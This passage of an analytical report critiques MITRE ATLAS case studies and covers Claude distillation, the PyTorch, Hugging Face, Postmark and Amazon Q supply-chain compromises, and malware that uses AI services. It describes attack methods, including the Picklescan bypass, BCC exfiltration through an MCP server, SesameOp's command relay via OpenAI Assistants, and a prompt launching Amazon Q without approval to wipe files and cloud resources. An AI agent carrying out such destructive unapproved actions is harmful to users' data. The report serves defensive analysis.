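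ATLAS presents some of Anthropic's arguments as facts. Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards against misuse, while ATLAS states that the models lack these safeguards. ATLAS also refers to "Anthropic's export controls", although the US government imposes the controls. Neither the ATLAS record nor Anthropic's report includes a response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

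### An attack or a breach of terms

Whether CS0056 belongs in a catalogue of attacks depends on what was wrong with the companies' conduct. In February, Anthropic called the campaigns "attacks" and said they violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. It did not allege that anyone had broken into its systems or taken Claude's weights. Claude answered the questions it received, as it does for any customer. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the companies of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's statement does not include that accusation. The magazine presented the dispute as being about where standard industry practice begins.

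The argument for calling it an attack is that the companies allegedly used deception. They are said to have run thousands of false accounts and coordinated them to avoid detection, which ordinary customers don't do. ATLAS also doesn't require a crime, and its technique of extracting a model through its API fits what Anthropic described. But the same technique covers the Berkeley exercise, so the match is little indication of how serious the conduct was.

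In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI sided with Anthropic in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but call this use of it "malicious". Yet they, too, describe the companies' unauthorized access as a violation of terms of use.

ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Hacker News, says Anthropic alleged in September that distillation networks had also used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. That would be theft whether or not distillation itself is. The allegation also connects the case to LLMjacking, because Sysdig had suggested in 2024 that some LLMjacking thieves might want training data.

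### Distillation since the ATLAS record

MITRE added CS0056 in March 2026 and had not updated it as of release 2026.07. Much larger figures have appeared since. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day.

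Alibaba's campaign involved more than nine times as many exchanges as those of all three companies in the February report combined, from far fewer accounts. It used just over 3,500 accounts, with an average of roughly 43,000 exchanges each, compared with fewer than 700 per account in the earlier campaigns. Either the later campaign used each account much more heavily, or Anthropic counted accounts differently.

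ClawBeat's summary counts seven accused labs and describes new methods. Some labs fed Claude people's conversations with the labs' own models. Others passed customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, or bought transcripts from resellers. If this is right, the people harmed include users whose messages went to Claude when they thought they were talking to another company's model.

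The US advisory names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. It says they took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. The agencies don't sell security products, but they work for a government that is competing with China's.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Neither could have contributed to the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, in which case the dates are wrong. The error is a reason not to treat every detail in the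 advisory as established, though it does not refute the accusation.

The claim that distillation is the "core" of these companies' work is also hard to test. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's measure distillation's role across China's AI sector. Measuring it would require training similar models with and without the distilled data, or seeing the companies' training records.

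In 2023, the founder of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026) in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. This suggests that at least one large Chinese developer thought it could manage without distillation.

Anthropic has responded with better detection, stricter checks on the types of account that distillers most often exploit, and changes meant to make Claude's answers less useful for training. The agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Berkeley researchers' defense was similar, but it made translations slightly worse for everyone. Altering answers only for suspects would spare most customers, but those wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why.

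Stricter controls at some companies may also move the problem to others. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports, citing people with direct knowledge, that many Chinese developers have turned to Google's models since Anthropic and OpenAI tightened controls on theirs.

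## Malicious packages, and malware that uses AI services

The people who stole access to Claude and to Azure's image models wanted the models themselves, but the attackers in six other ATLAS incidents mostly wanted things such as login keys, emails or government documents. Four of these incidents are supply-chain compromises. In the other two, spies used an AI service to operate their malware.

| Supply-chain case | The trick | Who was exposed | Known damage |
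|---|---|---|---|
| CS0015, PyTorch | A public package with the same name as one of PyTorch's own | People who installed the Linux test version between 25 and 30 December 2022 | The uploader received data from an unknown number of computers |
| CS0031, Hugging Face | Malware in model files that the site's scanner could not read properly | Anyone who unpacked and loaded one of two models | None reported |
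| CS0053, Postmark | A copy of a real email tool, honest at first | Users of version 1.0.16 or later | Copied emails, number unknown |
| CS0047, Amazon Q | A destructive prompt in an official release | Users of version 1.84.0 | None, according to Amazon |

### PyTorch: the right name in the wrong place

Besides its stable releases, PyTorch has a "nightly" version for people who want to try the latest changes. In December 2022 the nightly version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own package index. Someone uploaded a different package under the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software.

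The standard installer, pip, could download either package. TechRepublic's *Machine-Learning Python package compromised in supply chain attack* quotes the PyTorch team's explanation that PyPI takes precedence, so anyone who installed the nightly version with pip got the false package instead of the real one. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. The uploader did not have to break into PyTorch's systems or wait for someone to mistype a name.

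MITRE ATLAS dates the compromise to 25–30 December. TechRepublic dates the upload to the afternoon of 30 December, but that is probably when PyTorch found out, since Tech Newsday's *PyTorch users warned of malicious copy in PyPI registry* says the team discovered the compromise that day. PyTorch announced the problem the same day, removed the dependency and renamed it. The compromise did not affect the stable releases.

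The package collected far more than it needed to identify a computer. It read:

- the computer's name, the username, the network address and the current folder
- environment variables, which often include passwords and keys for cloud services
- the system's list of user accounts and the user's Git settings
- everything in the folder where SSH, a program for logging in to other computers, keeps its keys
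- the first 1,000 files in the user's home directory

It then sent the data out in encrypted DNS queries. Computers use DNS to look up the address behind a website's name, so most networks let such queries through. A stolen SSH key could have given an attacker access to a company's training servers or unreleased models, but ATLAS does not document any case of this.

Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the package's creator denied any malicious intent and said that all the collected data had since been deleted. It does not report that the creator claimed to be a security researcher. ATLAS lists the actor as unknown and leaves out the denial.

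The statement confirms that the creator received data, but the rest is hard to believe or disprove. Someone testing for dependency confusion needs only a computer's name to prove that the package ran, not private keys or a thousand personal files. But ATLAS records no later use of the data. People who had installed the package could not check whether the creator had deleted everything, so they had good reason to replace their keys whatever the motive.

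### Hugging Face: code that ran before the file broke

In January 2025 ReversingLabs, a software security company, found two models on Hugging Face that contained malware. Hugging Face scans uploaded models, but its scanner had not marked either as unsafe.

Both models used Pickle, a common Python format for saving data. A Pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can run any Python code. Hugging Face warns about this in its documentation, but many developers still use the format because it is convenient.

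The trick worked because Python runs a file's instructions as it reads them, whereas the scanner, Picklescan, checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. An attacker could therefore put malicious code at the start of the file and an error further on. Python would run the code before reaching the error, while Picklescan would stop without reporting the code.

ReversingLabs tested this with a harmless Pickle file that wrote a short text file to the computer. Picklescan warned about the intact version. The researchers then inserted one byte just before the end of the Pickle file. Picklescan reported an error but no dangerous functions in the altered version, and Python still wrote the text file before stopping.

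In the two models from Hugging Face, the code at the start opened a reverse shell, like those on the Ray clusters, to a fixed internet address. PyTorch normally compresses its model files as ZIP archives, but these two used 7z. ReversingLabs thought this was probably why Picklescan had missed them. It also meant that PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them, so a victim would have had to unpack the file some other way first. MITRE writes in its summary that the models ran the reverse shell "when loaded" and does not mention this obstacle.

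The uploader also did little to attract victims. Neither model imitated a popular one, and the name of one was a row of zeros. ReversingLabs named no victims and thought the models looked more like a proof of concept for testing a new method than a finished attack. The reverse shell was real, though, and a criminal's test would look much like a researcher's.

Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. The scanner still relies on a list of forbidden functions, and researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, found other functions that could run code but were not on the list. ReversingLabs sells a competing scanner, which had flagged both models, but it is right that such a list can only stop methods its maintainers already know.

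Unlike PoisonGPT, in which researchers changed a model's answers, this attack used the model only to deliver malicious code. It would have worked equally well if the model had never answered a question.

### Postmark: one added line

Companies use the Postmark service to send emails such as receipts and password resets. Postmark published code for an MCP server, a program that offers tools to AI agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. With this server, a user can ask an agent to send an email through Postmark.

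In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that a developer had copied Postmark's code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public site for JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked as expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which put the developer's address in the blind-copy (BCC) field of every email. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry from Google's open-source security team, also records that the package turned malicious in that version and stole email data through BCC.

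The agent had no way to detect the copying, because it called the tool to send a message and the tool reported success. An MCP server may also be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary email library, because an agent can use it many times a day without a person looking at each message. But the added line would also have copied emails sent by an ordinary program. Unlike the poisoned ClawdBot skill, which contained text meant to mislead the agent, this package changed the tool without changing the agent's behavior.

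Koi estimated that the package was sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth of them were in active use, treated each of those 300 as a separate organization, and supposed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi called this a "guestimate", and other reports make it look shaky:

- ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives about 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm, which is little more than Koi's figure for one week.
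- Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's publication to 15 September and the malicious version to two days later.

If those dates are right, the package was harmless for two days. That doesn't fit well with Koi's warning about tools that are legitimate "for months" before they become malicious, or with ATLAS's description of an attacker who waited until the package had become popular, though both may describe the general danger well. The total also includes downloads of the clean versions, whose users were safe unless they upgraded, and probably some downloads by automated systems.

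The number of people who had emails stolen is therefore uncertain, and neither Koi nor ATLAS names a victim. Each victim could have been seriously harmed, since a password-reset email can be enough to take over an account. Deleting the package from npm did not remove it from computers where it was already running.

ATLAS lists the actor as "Unknown Bad Actor", although Koi described the developer as a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had other legitimate projects. The receiving address was on a domain that seemed to belong to one of those projects. When Koi asked him for an explanation, he did not reply, and he then deleted the package. Koi could only speculate about his motive.

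### Amazon Q: a command in plain English

Programmers can use Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, through an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. On 13 July 2025, a GitHub user called lkmanka58 added malicious code to the extension's public source code. Four days later, Amazon included the malicious code in an official release, version 1.84.0.

AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that Amazon's automated build system held a GitHub access token with overly broad permissions. The attacker obtained this token and used it to change the code. In SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), the person who claimed responsibility describes submitting a proposed change and then receiving "admin credentials on a silver platter". The two accounts are compatible if the proposed change triggered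 a build that exposed the token, but AWS does not say whether it did.

The added code was meant to start Amazon Q on the user's computer with one setting that let it use every tool without asking and another that stopped it from waiting for the user's replies. Amazon Q's instructions were to return the system to "a near-factory state". It was to delete the user's files, starting with the home directory, then find the user's Amazon cloud accounts and delete servers, stored data and user accounts there, keeping a log of what it deleted.

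The code contained a syntax error and did not run. AWS inspected it and concluded that it had not changed any customer's systems. The last step of the ATLAS procedure nevertheless states that the prompt "caused" Amazon Q to delete files and cloud resources. MITRE's summary of the case contradicts this, so a reader who looked only at the steps would wrongly believe that the deletions happened.

SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations, which is the total since the extension first appeared, not the number of people who received version 1.84.0. An official update to a popular extension could still have reached far more people than the other three attacks.

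404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the attacker told the outlet the aim was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater", and claimed to have had enough access to do much more damage. McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, adds that the attacker wanted to see whether Amazon would admit the problem, and judges that it did not.

The dates support that criticism. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* reports that AWS seems to have removed the prompt and changed its rules for outside contributions on 18 July. 404 Media published its story on 23 July, and AWS's bulletin has the same date. ATLAS gives 23 July as the day Amazon identified the problem, but on this evidence Amazon had known for days.

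The attacker's stated motive is plausible, because someone who wanted to destroy data could have tested the code first. The syntax error may have been deliberate. But the attacker could have made the same point with a harmless message, as Jamieson O'Reilly did with the ClawdBot skill. Sending strangers a command to erase their files, and relying on a mistake in the code to stop it, puts their data at great risk.

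ATLAS classifies the prompt as an injection, but it doesn't fit that category well. In the attacks on Copilot and Gemini, a user gave the assistant one task and hidden text diverted it to another. Here the code would have started a new session of Amazon Q with deletion as its only task. The agent would have been following instructions from the program that launched it, and the attacker was using it much as an ordinary virus writer uses a delete command. But security software that looks for malicious code may not recognize a prompt written in English.

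### SesameOp: OpenAI as a mailbox

In July 2025 Microsoft's incident response team investigated a break-in at an organization it has not named. The intruders had been in the network for several months and had tampered with copies of Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming software, so that its utilities loaded malicious code. The team found a new backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continuing access. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes how the backdoor received commands through OpenAI.

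The backdoor used the Assistants API, a service with which developers build custom AI agents called Assistants. Each Assistant has a name, a description and a set of instructions, which OpenAI stores in the developer's account. The intruders used these fields as labels on a mailbox:

1. The backdoor logged in to OpenAI with a key stored in its own code. If the infected computer was new, it registered the computer's name in the account.
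2. It downloaded the list of Assistants and read their descriptions. "SLEEP" told it to wait, and "Payload" meant that there was a command to collect.
3. It fetched the command, deleted the message and the Assistant from the account, then decrypted the command and ran it.
4. It compressed and encrypted the result and posted it as a new message.
5. It created an Assistant with the computer's name and the description "Result", so that the intruders would know where to look.

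OpenAI reviewed the account and found only limited API calls and no use of its models. Microsoft also said that the backdoor did not exploit a vulnerability or a configuration error. OpenAI's service stored and delivered messages for a paying or registered developer, as designed, and any online service that stores text could have been used the same way.

The choice still made sense for the intruders. A company that relies on OpenAI can't simply block it, as it could block a server that only malware contacts, and a few more connections to OpenAI would not stand out. The encryption kept OpenAI from reading the commands.

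Relying on an OpenAI account also made the backdoor easier to disrupt. After Microsoft shared what it knew, OpenAI disabled the key and the account, which cut off the backdoor's communications. Check Point's later exercise avoided this weakness by using Grok and Copilot, which did not require an account.

Microsoft judged that the purpose was long-term espionage, but it did not attribute the attack to a group or country or say what the intruders had taken. ATLAS names the target as the "OpenAI Assistants API". Naming the organization whose network the intruders entered would be more accurate, or at least recording that it is unknown. The ATLAS procedure lists only one step of the break-in, the relay through OpenAI.

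### LAMEHUG: asking a model for commands

The LAMEHUG malware used a language model. On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies. The sender had taken over an official email account and posed as a ministry representative. The attachment, "Appendix.pdf.zip", looked like a document but contained the LAMEHUG program. The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025) lists three variants, one of which had a file name advertising an uncensored AI image generator.

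LAMEHUG, malware that steals files, contained written descriptions of its tasks instead of the commands for finding files that most such malware contains. It sent these descriptions through Hugging Face's API to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returned commands, which the malware ran to gather information about the computer and search the Documents, Desktop and Downloads folders. LAMEHUG then sent what it had found to the attackers' servers.

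MITRE suggests that malware may be harder to detect when a model generates its commands. A scanner can't find a command that isn't in the file, and the model may word it differently each time. But a scanner can search for the descriptions given to the model, which were in the file. The malware also needed a working connection to Hugging Face, and a wrong answer from the model could have made it fail. Listing a computer's details and copying its documents takes only a few lines of ordinary code, so the attackers gained little new ability and may have been experimenting.

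CERT-UA linked LAMEHUG to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian state, "with a moderate level of confidence", according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) points out that CERT-UA did not explain its reasons. CERT-UA may have had good evidence that it could not publish. ATLAS names APT28 as the actor without mentioning that CERT-UA had only moderate confidence. So does MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), the entry in ATT&CK, which also calls LAMEHUG the first known malware to build AI directly into its attacks.

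The amount of damage is also unclear. MITRE's summary says the malware "was configured" to steal files, while the procedure says it did steal them. Neither gives the number of infected computers.

### AI as target and AI as instrument

AI is the target of an attack when the attacker makes an AI system fail, corrupts it, or takes something from it. It is an instrument when the attacker uses a working AI system against someone else. The six cases include both kinds of attack, and some hardly involve AI at all.

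| Case | What the attacker compromised or tried to reach | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| CS0015, PyTorch | Developers' computers | Nothing |
| CS0031, Hugging Face | The computer of anyone who loaded the model | Nothing, since the model file only carried the malware |
| CS0053, Postmark | Users' emails | Sent emails as asked, through an altered tool |
| CS0047, Amazon Q | Amazon's release process and users' data | Nothing, because the code failed, but it would have deleted the data |
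| CS0042, SesameOp | An organization's network | Nothing, since the service only stored messages |
| CS0044, LAMEHUG | Ukrainian officials' computers | Wrote commands on request |

None of these attacks depended on a model making an error. The supply-chain cases can still reasonably count as attacks on AI systems, if "AI systems" includes the libraries, model files and tools they are built from. Someone who controls a developer's copy of PyTorch may be able to change the models built with it, and the Postmark package did corrupt part of a working agent.

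SesameOp and LAMEHUG are harder to count as attacks on machine learning systems. When MITRE first asked for case studies in 2020, it wanted attacks that compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of such a system. SesameOp's operators did not alter OpenAI's models, take anything from them or interrupt the service. LAMEHUG's operators sent Qwen a request and received an answer. Both groups used an AI service to attack someone else, though the provider still has an interest in stopping them.

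Recording these cases is still useful. A security team that knows about SesameOp can check which programs on its network contact OpenAI, and Microsoft published a search query for this. AI companies can look for accounts that store encrypted messages but never use a model, or for the same request for system commands arriving from many computers. Often only these companies can see such activity, and their staff would look for it in a catalogue of AI threats. The model's role in malware may also grow. LAMEHUG asked for simple commands, but the same design would let a more capable model choose what to steal and how to react to defenses.

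One objection is that ATT&CK already covers ordinary intrusions and has included LAMEHUG since April 2026. The duplication itself does little harm, because defenders of ordinary networks and defenders of AI services may consult different catalogues. The greater risk is that someone will count all the ATLAS incidents and present the total as the number of real attacks on AI. The records have no field for the role AI played, and the target field doesn't reliably show it. For LAMEHUG, that field correctly lists Ukraine's security and defense sector, but for SesameOp it lists the service that carried the messages. A field showing whether AI was the target or the instrument would let MITRE keep both cases without inflating the total.

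## How many cases involved real adversaries

In release 2026.07, MITRE labels 18 of the 68 case studies (26%) "incident" and the other 50 "exercise". EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, describes ATLAS as containing "57 real-world case studies". Many readers will take that phrase to mean real attacks, though it could also cover tests on real products. When ATLAS had 57 case studies, 40 of them were exercises.

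| Incident | Actor in ATLAS | Target in ATLAS | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS0002, VirusTotal | Unknown | VirusTotal | Vendors labeled mostly broken files as ransomware |
| CS0004, Shanghai | Two individuals | Tax office's facial recognition service | False invoices with a face value of about $76 million |
| CS0006, Clearview AI | Researchers at SpiderSilk | Facial recognition tool | Outsider reached private code, keys and videos |
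| CS0009, Tay | 4chan users | Tay | Offensive tweets, then a shutdown |
| CS0015, PyTorch | Unknown | PyTorch | Package sent out users' files and keys |
| CS0017, ID.me | One individual | California's benefits office | Losses of at least $3.4 million |
| CS0023, ShadowRay | Unknown | Exposed Ray clusters | Intruders mined cryptocurrency |
| CS0030, LLMjacking | Unknown | Cloud-based language models | Intruders used models on stolen accounts |
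| CS0031, Hugging Face | Unknown | Hugging Face users | No reported victims |
| CS0032, phishing pages | Unknown | Commercial phishing detector | Detector was unsure about the pages |
| CS0034, ProKYC | ProKYC, a criminal group | Identity checks | Tool on sale, no specific fraud |
| CS0042, SesameOp | Unknown | OpenAI's Assistants API | Spies controlled computers in an unnamed organization |
| CS0043, Skynet | Unknown | AI tools for malware analysis | Prompt failed in tests |
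| CS0044, LAMEHUG | APT28 | Ukraine's security and defense sector | File theft, extent unknown |
| CS0047, Amazon Q | lkmanka58 | Amazon Q extension | Code failed to run |
| CS0053, Postmark | Unknown | Postmark's MCP server | Tool copied emails, number unknown |
| CS0056, distillation | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Claude | Over 16 million exchanges, according to Anthropic |
| CS0057, Storm-2139 | Storm-2139 | Azure OpenAI Service | Users made prohibited images |

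Nine of the 18 records list the actor as unknown, sometimes with a label such as "Unknown Threat Actor" or "Unknown Bad Actor". Those labels imply a hostile motive, which the evidence doesn't always support.

Some of the 18 records also cover more than one attack. The ID.me record covers at least 180 false claims by one man, the phishing record covers pages by an unknown number of criminals, and the distillation record combines campaigns by three companies. The number of records therefore doesn't measure how many attackers there were or how many people they harmed.

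### The share over time

The first 13 records, which made up the collection when the ATLAS website launched, include four incidents (31%). The next 29 include seven (24%), and the last 26 also include seven (27%). These differences are too small to mean much, since changing one label among the first 13 would move their share by about eight percentage points.

Sorting the cases by the year of the event gives a similar result, except at the end:

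| ATLAS date | Incidents | All cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2021 | 5 | 16 | 31% |
| 2022–2023 | 3 | 11 | 27% |
| 2024 | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| 2025 | 6 | 21 | 29% |
| 2026, to July | 1 | 8 | 13% |

The low figure for 2026 may rise. Researchers can publish their own test as soon as the vendor has had time to respond, but someone has to discover and investigate a real attack before MITRE can record it.

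The newest records also lean towards exercises. MITRE added 11 records in June and July 2026, and only one of them, Storm-2139, is an incident. Before that, incidents had made up 30% of the collection. If each new record had a 30% chance of being an incident, the chance of getting one or none in 11 would be

$$0.7^{11} + 11 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^{10} \approx 0.11$$

or about one in nine. That is not unusual enough to suggest a change in how MITRE chooses cases. Nor does the fairly steady share show that real attacks have grown at the same pace as research, because MITRE's editors and contributors decide what goes into the collection.

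### Clearview AI: an incident without an attacker

Clearview AI sells a tool that identifies people from a photograph. It has copied billions of pictures from social media and other websites, and its customers include law enforcement agencies. In April 2020 Mossab Hussein of SpiderSilk, a security company in Dubai, found that outsiders could get into Clearview's private code repository. The repository had a password, but an error in the server's settings let anyone register as a new user, as Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps* explains.

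The exposed server contained the source code for Clearview's apps, secret keys, and credentials for its cloud storage, which held finished and unreleased versions of the apps. According to Engadget's *Server screw-up exposes Clearview’s facial recognition AI software*, Hussein also found Slack access tokens that would have let a stranger read the company's internal messages without a password.

Part of the storage held about 70,000 videos from a camera in a residential building in Manhattan. The camera was a prototype that Clearview has since discontinued. The company said it had "collected some raw video strictly for debugging purposes" and that the building's management had agreed. Engadget does not report whether the residents had agreed.

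The MITRE procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher registered an account on the private repository.
2. Credentials in the repository opened the cloud storage, where he found the apps, tokens and videos.
3. Adversaries "could have" downloaded training data and learned about Clearview's software and models.
4. Future versions of the app "could have been compromised", which would have made its facial recognition worse or malicious.

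This record has the same label as the ID.me fraud, even though only the first two steps it describes happened. The other two are what someone else might have done.

MITRE also goes too far in its summary by claiming that access to training data would let a bad actor cause any misclassification they wanted in the deployed model. An attacker who could read the data would still have to alter it and wait for Clearview to retrain on it, or alter the app and get Clearview to release it. The exposed keys might have made this possible, but neither article reports that anyone tried. The videos may not have been training data, since Clearview said it used them for debugging.

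CS0006 doesn't count as a case with a real adversary, because the only person known to have used the error was Hussein, a researcher who reported it. The exposure was still serious, and these accounts don't rule out that a criminal found the error first.

Engadget mentions an earlier breach at Clearview that leaked a list of businesses using its services. A real adversary may have carried out that breach, but ATLAS has no record of it.

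### Four stricter questions

The other 17 incidents need a closer look too. Four questions separate the ones that show a real attacker harming someone by attacking a model from those that show something less:

- **Adversary:** was the actor a real adversary and not a tester?
- **Victim:** did the attack affect anyone, or was it only a tool, a prototype or a failed attempt?
- **AI as target:** was an AI system the target of the attack, or only an instrument?
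- **Model:** did the attacker try to fool, corrupt, steer or copy the model itself, instead of stealing credentials or planting ordinary malware?

A question mark in the table means that the evidence is weak or that the answer depends on a debatable definition.

| Incident | Adversary | Victim | AI as target | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS0002, VirusTotal | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| CS0004, Shanghai | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
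| CS0006, Clearview AI | No | Yes | ? | No |
| CS0009, Tay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CS0015, PyTorch | ? | Yes | ? | No |
| CS0017, ID.me | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |
| CS0023, ShadowRay | Yes | Yes | ? | No |
| CS0030, LLMjacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CS0031, Hugging Face | ? | No | ? | No |
| CS0032, phishing pages | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes |
| CS0034, ProKYC | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| CS0042, SesameOp | Yes | Yes | No | No |
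| CS0043, Skynet | ? | No | Yes | Yes |
| CS0044, LAMEHUG | Yes | ? | No | No |
| CS0047, Amazon Q | ? | No | ? | ? |
| CS0053, Postmark | Yes | ? | ? | No |
| CS0056, distillation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CS0057, Storm-2139 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Twelve incidents clearly involved a real adversary. Five more are doubtful because the actor may have been testing, experimenting or making a point. For example, the uploader of the false PyTorch package denied malicious intent, and the person behind the Amazon Q prompt claimed to be exposing poor security. The Postmark developer's motive is also unknown, but his case is among the twelve because he secretly copied strangers' emails and never presented it as a test.

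If a case must have a victim to count, eight clearly qualify. ProKYC no longer counts because the record identifies no completed fraud. The phishing pages, LAMEHUG and Postmark become doubtful because, in each case, someone reports at least partial success but there is no confirmed theft from a particular person or organization.

Six clear cases remain after the third question. SesameOp doesn't qualify because its operators used OpenAI's service to pass messages. ShadowRay is doubtful because, although the intruders took over clusters that ran AI work, they could have mined cryptocurrency on any powerful computer.

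The fourth question rules out LLMjacking because the thieves used the models as any customer would. ID.me becomes doubtful because the face comparison was correct and the check of the forged license failed. That leaves four clear cases: Shanghai, Tay, distillation and Storm-2139. Tay qualifies whether or not it learned from its users, because they steered what it wrote.

### How much the doubtful cases matter

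| Condition, added to those above it | Clear cases | With all doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled "incident" | 18 | 18 |
| Real adversary | 12 | 17 |
| Someone was affected | 8 | 13 |
| AI was the target | 6 | 11 |
| The attack was on the model itself | 4 | 7 |

On these classifications, between 18% and 25% of the 68 case studies involved a real adversary. Between four and seven of the 68 (6% to 10%) show a real adversary affecting someone through an attack on a model. The higher count includes three doubtful cases: VirusTotal, ID.me and the phishing pages.

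More evidence would not settle all three cases. The facts of the ID.me fraud are well established, but it is unclear whether forging a document counts as an attack on a model. A list of people who had entered their passwords would settle the case of the phishing pages. VirusTotal is doubtful on every question, so resolving one of them would not make it a clear case.

If the distillation case is treated as a breach of Anthropic's terms and not an attack, each total below the first drops by one, leaving three to six cases in the last row.

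The count could also include cases without a victim, since defenders may care as much about what attackers try as about what succeeds. ProKYC would then count again and the phishing pages would become a clear case, making six clear attacks or attempts on a model by real adversaries. Adding the doubtful cases brings the total to ten, including Skynet and Amazon Q.

### Exercises that resemble incidents

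Some of the exercises are hard to tell apart from the Clearview case. In five of them, researchers entered or disrupted systems belonging to other people, or got strangers to act on a deception:

- **CS0016, MathGPT:** Stumpp obtained a secret key and crashed an app that was open to the public.
- **CS0027, fake organizations:** a researcher drew real employees into false company accounts.
- **CS0028, container registries:** Trend Micro's researchers downloaded files from other companies' private registries.
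- **CS0048, exposed ClawdBot panels:** O'Reilly took credentials from strangers' assistants and ran commands on at least one.
- **CS0049, the poisoned skill:** sixteen users downloaded and ran O'Reilly's code.

MITRE labels all five "exercise", although its summary of the MathGPT case calls the event an "incident". If MITRE labeled all five as incidents, as it does Clearview, there would be 23 incidents, or 34% of the collection; if it instead labeled Clearview an exercise, there would be 17, or 25%. Neither change would affect the number of real adversaries, because all the people involved were researchers.

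Other databases distinguish exercises from incidents differently. MITRE classifies the test with invented package names (CS0022) as an exercise, but the AI Incident Database has an entry for the same problem (Incident 731), which MITRE's record cites. Totals from the two collections are therefore not comparable.

The labels would be more useful if they separated the actor's purpose from the effect on outsiders. Clearview and the poisoned skill would then be labeled as research that reached real systems or people, Skynet as a prototype by an unknown author, and ID.me as a crime with victims.

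### Why more techniques than cases are "realized"

The maturity grades suggest much more real-world activity than the incident labels do. The first 120 techniques and sub-techniques in the file, from AML.T0000 to AML.T0075, have these grades:

| Grade | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Realized | 52 | 43% |
| Demonstrated | 53 | 44% |
| Feasible | 15 | 13% |

Many of the later entries concern AI agents, so the share for the full list may be different.

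The two shares measure different things, because one incident can provide evidence for many grades. In the Shanghai case, for example, seven of the techniques in its eight steps are among the first 120, and all seven are graded realized. They include buying cheap phones, registering accounts and causing financial harm, as well as evading a model.

Sub-techniques increase this effect. "Consumer Hardware", the entry for the phones, belongs to the broader technique "Acquire Infrastructure", which has its own grade. In all nine families where a sub-technique is realized, the broader technique is realized too. Four of the seven Shanghai techniques are sub-techniques, and they belong to three broader techniques. The Shanghai case alone is therefore enough to support ten of the 52 realized grades, though other incidents also support some of them.

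Readers can also learn little about AI from many of the grades. For 18 of the 52, MITRE lists only "Enterprise" as the platform and none of its three categories of AI system. These 18 include phishing, using valid accounts and opening a reverse shell, which criminals used long before they attacked AI systems.

A grade can rest on doubtful cases. MITRE grades "Training Data Poisoning" as realized, and the incidents it describes as poisoning are Tay, where poisoning is plausible but unproven, and VirusTotal, where nobody has identified a damaged model. It also grades "Acquire Public AI Artifacts" as realized, although it grades the three sub-techniques as only demonstrated. One incident that lists this technique is Clearview, where it is something adversaries "could have" done. If MITRE based the grade on Clearview, it counted a possible step as one that happened.

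Other grades are too low. "Deepfake-Assisted Phishing" has the lowest grade, "feasible", but MITRE's description of it cites both an FBI warning about real scams and a fraud that reportedly cost the engineering company Arup $25 million. None of the 68 case studies covers a scam of this kind, which may explain the grade.

MITRE (2026) has added a filter to the ATLAS website that sorts techniques by maturity, to help users prioritize between emerging and mature threats. A security team can use it to find techniques that MITRE judges to have some real-world precedent, but still has to read the underlying incidents to learn how recently attackers used a technique and whether it worked.

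## What the cases show about attacker behavior

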